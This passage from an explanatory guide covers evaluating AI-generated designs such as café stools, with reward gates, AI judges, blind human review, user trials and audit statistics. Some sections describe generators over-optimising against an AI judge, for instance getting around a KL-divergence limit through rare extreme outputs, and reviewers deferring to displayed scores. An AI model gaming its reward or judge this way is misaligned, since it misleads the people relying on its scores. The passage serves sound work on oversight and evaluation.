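The same principle works for rewards. *From Intent to Execution* (2025) multiplies the whole reward for a CAD program by a factor that is zero if the program doesn't run:

R = R(runs) × [λ₁ × R(geometry) + λ₂ × R(evaluator)].

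This is a gate like the one for the stool's must-have criteria. In LLMForge's weighted sum, by contrast, a valid mesh counts for only 10%. Software tests such as CADTests can serve as both a gate and feedback.

A strict gate makes training harder because, when every attempt fails, the reward doesn't show which came closest to passing. Zhai and colleagues therefore also reward a program for containing the right kinds of operations and dimensions, even if it doesn't run. The table shows three of the reward combinations they tested. Overlap is the volume that the generated and reference solids share, divided by their combined volume. Preserved relations are properties such as symmetry and shared axes.

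| Reward | Overlap | Preserved relations |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.717 | 0.903 |
| Runs + overlap | 0.700 | 0.897 |
| Runs + code content | 0.654 | 0.908 |
| Runs + code content + overlap | 0.734 | 0.913 |

The differences are small, but when overlap was rewarded without partial credit for code, even the overlap ended up slightly lower than before. It is sensible to allow partial credit during training and apply the strict gate when choosing designs to show the owner.

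The "preserved relations" column is also a measure that the generator never received as a reward, so its rise from 0.903 to 0.913 is better evidence than a rise in the reward would be. It isn't fully independent, because the reward for code content covers some of the same relations. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* used PickScore in the same way for image generators. PickScore rose with the training score at first, then stalled or fell, and the researchers could have used that change to decide when to stop training.

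A second judge helps only if it detects faults that the first one misses. Hong and colleagues tested eight existing scoring models on 202 pairs of images, each with one sound image and one with structural faults. The models scored the sound image higher in 39–68% of the pairs, counting ties as half, so most of them would have been poor at catching faults that another missed. The researchers then tuned a VLM's prompt on about 200 labelled images to detect such faults, and it reached 80%. Adding it to the training reward produced the gain in realism shown above. The café team could label 200 pictures of stools in an afternoon, marking those with floating seats or missing legs. Once the team adds this check to the reward, though, it needs another judge that is not part of the reward. It also needs a new one if it repeatedly uses the outside judge to choose between versions of the generator,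 because that also selects for high scores from that judge.

The simplest precaution is to limit optimisation. A team can cap the number of candidates or revisions, stop training early, or penalise the generator for moving too far from its starting point. The rise and fall of the gold score supports such a cap, but a limit on KL divergence gives no guarantee. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a generator can reach any average score while its KL divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero, by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally producing something with an extremely high score. The formula with M doesn't give a usable number for a prompted judge, which hasn't learned from a set of comparisons, so the team can find a cap by experiment. It can pick winners from pools of 10, 30, 100 and 300 stools, repeat this several times, and have an expert rate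 the winners without knowing the pool size. The team can then set the cap at the pool size where the expert's ratings stop rising.

Separate scores make it easier to see what a generator has sacrificed. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives an example in which an image generator, trained for 500 steps on a single preference score, HPSv3, produced a picture that scored well overall but violated the prompt. Scores for individual criteria showed that the picture had high visual quality but failed on prompt details and structure. Separate scores also exposed INTELLECT in the LLMForge study. Adding separate scores into one reward is less effective. When Hong and colleagues trained on the preference and object scores together, the results were more balanced, but the colours were still oversaturated and the structural faults remained because neither score penalised these problems.

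People should check the highest-scoring designs before anyone builds them, because these are the ones the judge is most likely to have overrated. Suppose a judge with r = 0.26 shortlists its top ten of 100 stools, and an expert who always recognises the best one chooses from those. The expected gain is about 1.95 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 from automatically taking the top scorer. The same expert choosing from ten random stools would gain 1.54, so most of the benefit comes from the expert and about 0.4 from the judge. A real expert would gain less, but the comparison shows how much a team can lose by leaving the final choice to the judge.

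The check also tests the judge. By the same arithmetic, the ten shortlisted stools should be about 0.45 standard deviations better than the pool's average. The team can mix them with ten random stools, hide the scores and ask the expert to rate all twenty. Because ten stools are a small sample, the team should repeat this with new pools. If the shortlisted stools are repeatedly no better than the random ones, the judge's scores are no longer helping the team find better designs, even if the scores are still rising.

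## Having designers and users check the result

The café team now has a shortlist of generated stools and a score for each, but nobody has sat on one. Software has calculated how hard a push it would take to tip them over, and an AI judge has estimated from pictures how light they look. People still have to find out whether a stool feels sturdy to sit on and whether it is what the owner had in mind.

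### Which questions each group can answer

| Who | Can answer | Is a poor guide to |
|---|---|---|
| The owner and the designer, who set the goal | Is this what we meant, including what the brief left out? | How the stool strikes someone seeing it for the first time |
| Independent experts, such as furniture makers | Can a workshop build it, will it last, and is it new? | What this owner wants |
| Customers and staff | Does it feel sturdy, is it comfortable, and can I lift it? | Whether a joint will crack after a year |

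The team should keep these groups' answers separate. If the owner gives a stool 6 out of 7 and customers give it 2, the average of 4 matches neither opinion. Customers should decide whether the stool feels sturdy, because they are the ones who sit on it. The team should also heed a furniture maker's warning about a weak weld, however many people like the stool.

Experts as well as customers should judge novelty. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of AI-generated product ideas, asked potential customers to rate how novel the ideas were. It also points out that language models were trained on online retailers' product catalogues. A generated stool may therefore resemble one already on sale, and a furniture maker is more likely than a customer to recognise the resemblance.

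### Comparing generated and human designs blind

To find out whether the generator does better than a person, the team can give a furniture designer the same brief and budget. One workshop then builds both stools with the same finish, and reviewers see them labeled A and B, in random order.

Published comparisons can't replace this one, because their results vary with the task. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* cites a blind evaluation of packaging ideas in which ChatGPT's ideas scored higher on novelty than those of professionals. It also cites a contest for business ideas about reuse and recycling, in which the AI's ideas scored lower.

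The evidence on whether reviewers need to be blind to a design's source is also mixed. In *Creative destruction* (2026), consumers said how much they would pay for games designed by people and by AI, and only some of them knew who had designed each game. Knowing made no significant difference to the gap in what they would pay for the two kinds of game, and consumers who knew still preferred the AI's games. By contrast, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that people's ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Hiding the source takes almost no effort, so the café team may as well do it.

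Reviewers may guess the source of a design even when it is hidden. *Creative destruction* therefore asked participants in one blind group how likely it was that a human had designed each game. The café team can ask the same question at the end. If most people guess correctly, the comparison was not really blind.

### Structured expert review

Experts need enough time to review each design. In *How Generative AI supports human in conceptual design* (2025), five professional designers each rated 40 concepts on novelty, feasibility, usability, range of functions and cost. The session lasted about 30 minutes, or about 45 seconds per concept and nine seconds per rating. That may be enough time to form a first impression of novelty, but it is hardly enough to work out what a product would cost to make and maintain.

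*The Human Creativity Benchmark* uses a more careful procedure. Five evaluators in each field compared four anonymous outputs for the same prompt in all six possible pairs. For each pair, they chose the output they preferred and explained why in writing. They also rated the outputs on scales.

Written reasons help the team tell taste from faults. If two furniture makers prefer stool A and a third prefers B for its colour, the team can count votes, but if the third rejects A because its seat will work loose, the team should check the seat. Three makers could review ten stools in an hour, spending about six minutes on each, using the calculated figures and CAD models they can rotate.

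### A user trial of the stool

A painted full-size model in foam or cardboard is enough for judging looks alone. A prototype for judging sturdiness needs the same materials, joints and glue as the production version, since a hand-finished joint may be tighter than one from the production line.

The team builds its best candidate and buys a new copy of the café's present stool, so that scratches and loose screws don't count against the old design. A workshop loads the prototype to 2,000 N and repeats the tipping test before anyone sits on it. The team then recruits 30 customers, eight of whom weigh more than 90 kg, and doesn't mention how anyone designed the stool. Each person goes through the same steps:

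1. From the café door, they look at both stools and answer "Which one looks lighter?" The stools swap places for half the participants.
2. They sit on the new stool for five minutes, lean over to pick up a bag, and answer "Would you call this stool sturdy?" with yes or no.
3. They say whether anything moved or made a noise, and what they would change.

The team writes down its decision rule before the first customer arrives. The stool passes if

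- at least 20 of the 30 say it looks lighter than the present one,
- at least 24 of the 30 call it sturdy, and
- no more than two of the eight heaviest say it is not sturdy.

Anyone nearly falling stops the trial, whatever the totals.

These numbers come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count. If the stools looked equally light and people chose at random, 20 or more would pick the new one only 4.9% of the time. If 80% of all customers would find the new one lighter, it would reach 20 about 97% of the time. A stool that 90% of customers would call sturdy has a 97% chance of reaching 24, while one that only 70% would call sturdy has a 16% chance. The third condition is there because heavy customers put the most load on the joints, and the other 22 people's answers could outweigh theirs.

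Suppose 23 out of 30 people say the new stool looks lighter and 26 call it sturdy. Both totals pass, but the stool fails because three of the four people who didn't call it sturdy are among the eight heaviest. Without a written rule, the team would probably have accepted 26 out of 30. Since most of the complaints came from heavier people, the designer stiffens the frame and repeats the trial with new participants. Adding ten more people to the first trial in the hope of a better result would be unfair, because a team that keeps adding people until the stool passes will eventually approve some bad stools.

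Thirty people still give only a rough estimate. With 26 saying yes, the share of all customers who would call the stool sturdy could plausibly be between 70% and 95%.

### Longer use

A longer trial can reveal problems that five minutes on a stool won't, such as a joint loosening, a finish wearing through or staff growing tired of lifting the stool every night. The team can put four prototypes in the café for six weeks and measure the sway under a 150 N push at the start and the end. If the sway has grown from 3 mm to 6 mm, the stool no longer meets its criterion. Staff can record complaints, repairs and which stools customers choose when both kinds are free, since people don't always sit on the stool they said they liked.

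Café use also involves conditions that people planning a trial may not think to include, such as wet floors, children, and a stool left against a radiator.

### How the presentation changes the choice

People make mistakes when they review generated designs. In the drone experiment by Xu and colleagues, 29 of the participants were drone hobbyists and 127 were engineering students, all from one US university. Each person judged every set of drones three times, once with interactive 3D renderings, once with performance figures, and once with both. The table shows how often they chose the drone the researchers had calculated to be best.

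| Drones in the set | Renderings only | Figures only | Both | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.6% | 96.9% | 63.8% | 50% |
| 8 | 1.3% | 47.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 0.6% | 41.3% | 24.4% | 6.3% |

With renderings alone, people did far worse than chance. The set of two is the clearest case, because the better drone hovered for twice as long, lifted nearly twice as much and cost less. Participants chose it 155 times in the figures-only round, but in 55 of those cases they switched to the more ordinary-looking drone once the rendering appeared. Some said they didn't believe such an odd machine would fly. That doubt wasn't unreasonable, since the instructions warned that the designs might not work in real life.

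The results for the larger sets are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues ranked the drones by hover time, total cost, maximum lift and effective lift, with equal weights. Effective lift is maximum lift minus the drone's own weight, so lift was effectively counted twice. In the set of 16, the top-ranked drone cost $1,584. The drone that most people chose when they saw both renderings and figures cost $806 and had 64% of the top-ranked drone's lift and 82% of its hover time, so a sensible engineer might prefer it.

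All three winners also had unusual shapes, so a preference for conventional designs lowered people's accuracy. Pictures might have helped if the best drone had looked ordinary. The participants were all students, and Xu and colleagues recommend repeating the study with professionals.

They suggest showing the figures first and adding renderings later. The café team can do this for stability and strength. For "looks light", it should show the renderings first, since people, like the AI judge, should see the stool before they know its weight.

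### Prompting designers to think again

Designers can also overlook a mistake in their own specification. In *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people with mechanical engineering backgrounds to design a ship's engine bracket with the generative tool in the CAD program Autodesk Fusion 360. All of them knew Fusion 360 but not its generative tool. They entered the loads, the space to keep clear for bolts, and the materials, and the tool produced about 20 brackets to choose from.

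Fifteen of the designers had help from what they believed was an AI voice assistant, but was actually a person listening in and typing the messages. One group of five heard only questions, such as why the tool might have produced these shapes. A second group got suggestions, along with prompts to plan the work and sketch the forces. Experts from Autodesk helped the third group however they liked, short of telling the designer what to do. The last five designers worked without the assistant. Each bracket could earn one point for strength, correct loads, sensible mass, room for the bolts and overall size.

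| Support | Average score out of 5 | Brackets that passed the strength simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 4.0 | 4 of 5 |
| Planning, sketching and suggestions | 3.2 | 3 of 5 |
| Autodesk experts | 3.4 | 4 of 5 |
| None | 1.0 | 0 of 5 |

All five designers without help entered the wrong loads, so the tool optimised their brackets for those loads. Each designer then chose three brackets, and even the best of the three failed the strength simulation. The designers had not noticed the error by looking at the finished shapes. With help, 11 of 15 brackets passed, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The groups are too small to show which kind of help works best. The helpers also knew which mistakes designers usually make on this task, so real software might do less well.

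The questions sometimes did harm. One designer had set the loads correctly but changed them for the worse when asked what would happen if they were wrong. Another became more convinced of a mistaken load after explaining the reasoning behind it. The café's designer could ask similar questions, such as where the sitter's weight goes and how staff will pick the stool up, but should settle the answers by calculation where possible.

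### Deferring to a displayed score

A reviewer who can see the AI judge's score may simply repeat it. The experiments on this come from other fields. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations by theme, with five people per excerpt. Without AI suggestions, a majority of the five chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. That rose to 81–87% when workers saw the suggestions, even when they were told the suggestions came from AI. Workers who saw the suggestions were no faster, but felt more confident.

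This also made the model look better than it was. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels, where 1 is perfect, but 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The café's experts should therefore rate the validation sample without seeing the judge's scores.

Expertise may not keep reviewers from being swayed by an AI's explanations. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, ran an experiment in which 72 experts and 156 other screeners assessed 48 entries to a global health competition. Some saw a pass or fail recommendation from GPT-4, some also saw its written reasons, and some saw neither. On subjective criteria, people followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons, and experts did not differ from the other screeners.

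A second paper on the experiment, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that screeners with either kind of AI help did better than those without. Adding reasons to the AI's recommendations made screeners more likely to follow them but didn't improve the quality of their decisions, and may have led them to reject more promising but unconventional ideas. A team could still decide to trust a good AI judge, but it can't count a reviewer who has seen the AI's score as an independent check.

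*Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence from design. It reports interviews with 12 graphic designers at an online advertising company. Software predicts how well each advertisement will perform, and the designers have to beat the score of the best one already running. They finish about nine advertisements a day, normally without review by another designer.

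Several designers found the score reassuring. One described the feeling as "AI chose it, so it must be good", and another had stopped asking colleagues for their opinion. Others disagreed with the score, including one who recalled a high score for a picture of the Earth exploding in a campaign aimed at women. Ten of the 12 complained about the time they spent on small adjustments to raise the score. The study shows that a required score can change how designers work even when they doubt it, but it doesn't measure whether the advertisements got better or worse. Most of its authors work for the company that developed the software.

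The café team should have reviewers record their own ratings before seeing the judge's score. They can then discuss the differences, but the team should use the first ratings to measure agreement. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, adds that human oversight means little unless people have the time, information and authority to correct the system.

### Where to spend limited time

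Suppose 400 stools pass the automatic checks and the designer has four hours, enough for 120 stools at two minutes each. Sixty of those places should go to stools where a person's opinion is likely to matter most:

- the 20 with the highest scores, which the judge is most likely to have overrated
- 20 on which the judge's repeated runs, or two different judges, disagree
- 20 unusual ones, such as those with the rarest combinations of legs, seat and material.

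Unusual stools need particular care, because people can be biased against them too. When judging function, the designer should look at a stool's calculated figures before its pictures, and should write down a reason for each rejection. If the reason is that the stool looks odd, the designer should build a quick model of it instead of rejecting it, unless the brief calls for an ordinary-looking stool.

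The other 60 places go to a random sample of the remaining 340 stools, which the judge proposes to discard. The designer looks at them without their scores, and a failure is any stool that the designer would have kept. If a share p of the 340 are failures, the chance of finding none in 60 checks is about (1 − p)⁶⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

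(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

After a clean audit, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 5%, or 17 of the 340 stools. (The exact limit is 15, because the designer has checked a large share of a small pool.) The limit after a clean audit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so the designer would need about 300 clean checks to lower it to 1%. One failure in 60 checks raises the limit to 7.7%, and two raise it to 10.1%.

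Whether 5% is acceptable depends on how many good stools there are. If the designer has found 20 good ones among those already reviewed, losing another 15 would be serious. By the same formula, four prototypes without a failure are weak evidence of durability, because the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%.

The calculation assumes that the designer recognises every failure. Staying alert gets harder as failures become rarer, and Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that the pay needed to keep people checking carefully rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. The team can test the designer's attention by mixing in a few stools that the owner already likes. If the designer picks out only half of them, the failure rate could still be as high as about 10% even when an audit of 60 finds no failures.

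### Why the audit says nothing about the winners

The 5% limit applies to a stool drawn at random from the 340, not to the 20 high scorers, which weren't in that pool. With the high scorers, the judge can make the opposite error of rating a stool too highly.

Sampling at random from the whole pool wouldn't solve this. Suppose a rendering fault like the missing seat gives ten stools in a pool of 1,000 the ten highest scores for lightness. A random sample of 60 has a 54% chance of containing none of them. The team would then report a failure rate of at most 5%, which would be correct because the true rate is 1%, even though all ten of the top-scoring stools would be failures.

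### When the judge may filter, rank or neither

A judge's mistakes are easier to correct when it ranks designs than when it filters them, because nobody looks again at the designs a filter discards. This advantage disappears if the designer looks at only the first ten of 400 ranked designs, because nobody sees the other 390 either.

The cut-off score matters as well as how closely the judge and reviewer agree. In 31 of the 200 pairs of beam scores that Stewart and colleagues compared, the judge gave a 3 where the reviewer gave a 2, so a filter that rejected everything the judge scored below 3 would have kept those beams.

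The table combines how serious a mistake would be with how well the judge agrees with experts on each criterion. Its kappa thresholds are starting points that a team should adjust. For the stool, "looks light" may belong in any row, depending on the validation results. Whatever the judge's kappa, tipping belongs in the last column, where the person decides from calculations and physical tests.

| Judge's agreement with experts | Small cost: one sketch lost among hundreds | Moderate cost: a prototype nobody wants | Serious cost: an injury or a large production order |
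|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa of 0.6 or more, and about as high as between two experts | Judge may filter, with a random audit | Judge may rank, and a person chooses | Person decides |
| Kappa of 0.2 to 0.6, or clearly lower than between two experts | Judge may rank, and people also see a random sample from lower down | Judge may set the viewing order, and a person reviews every candidate | Person decides |
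| Kappa below 0.2, or experts who hardly agree with each other | Person decides, after the team has clarified the criterion | Person decides | Person decides |
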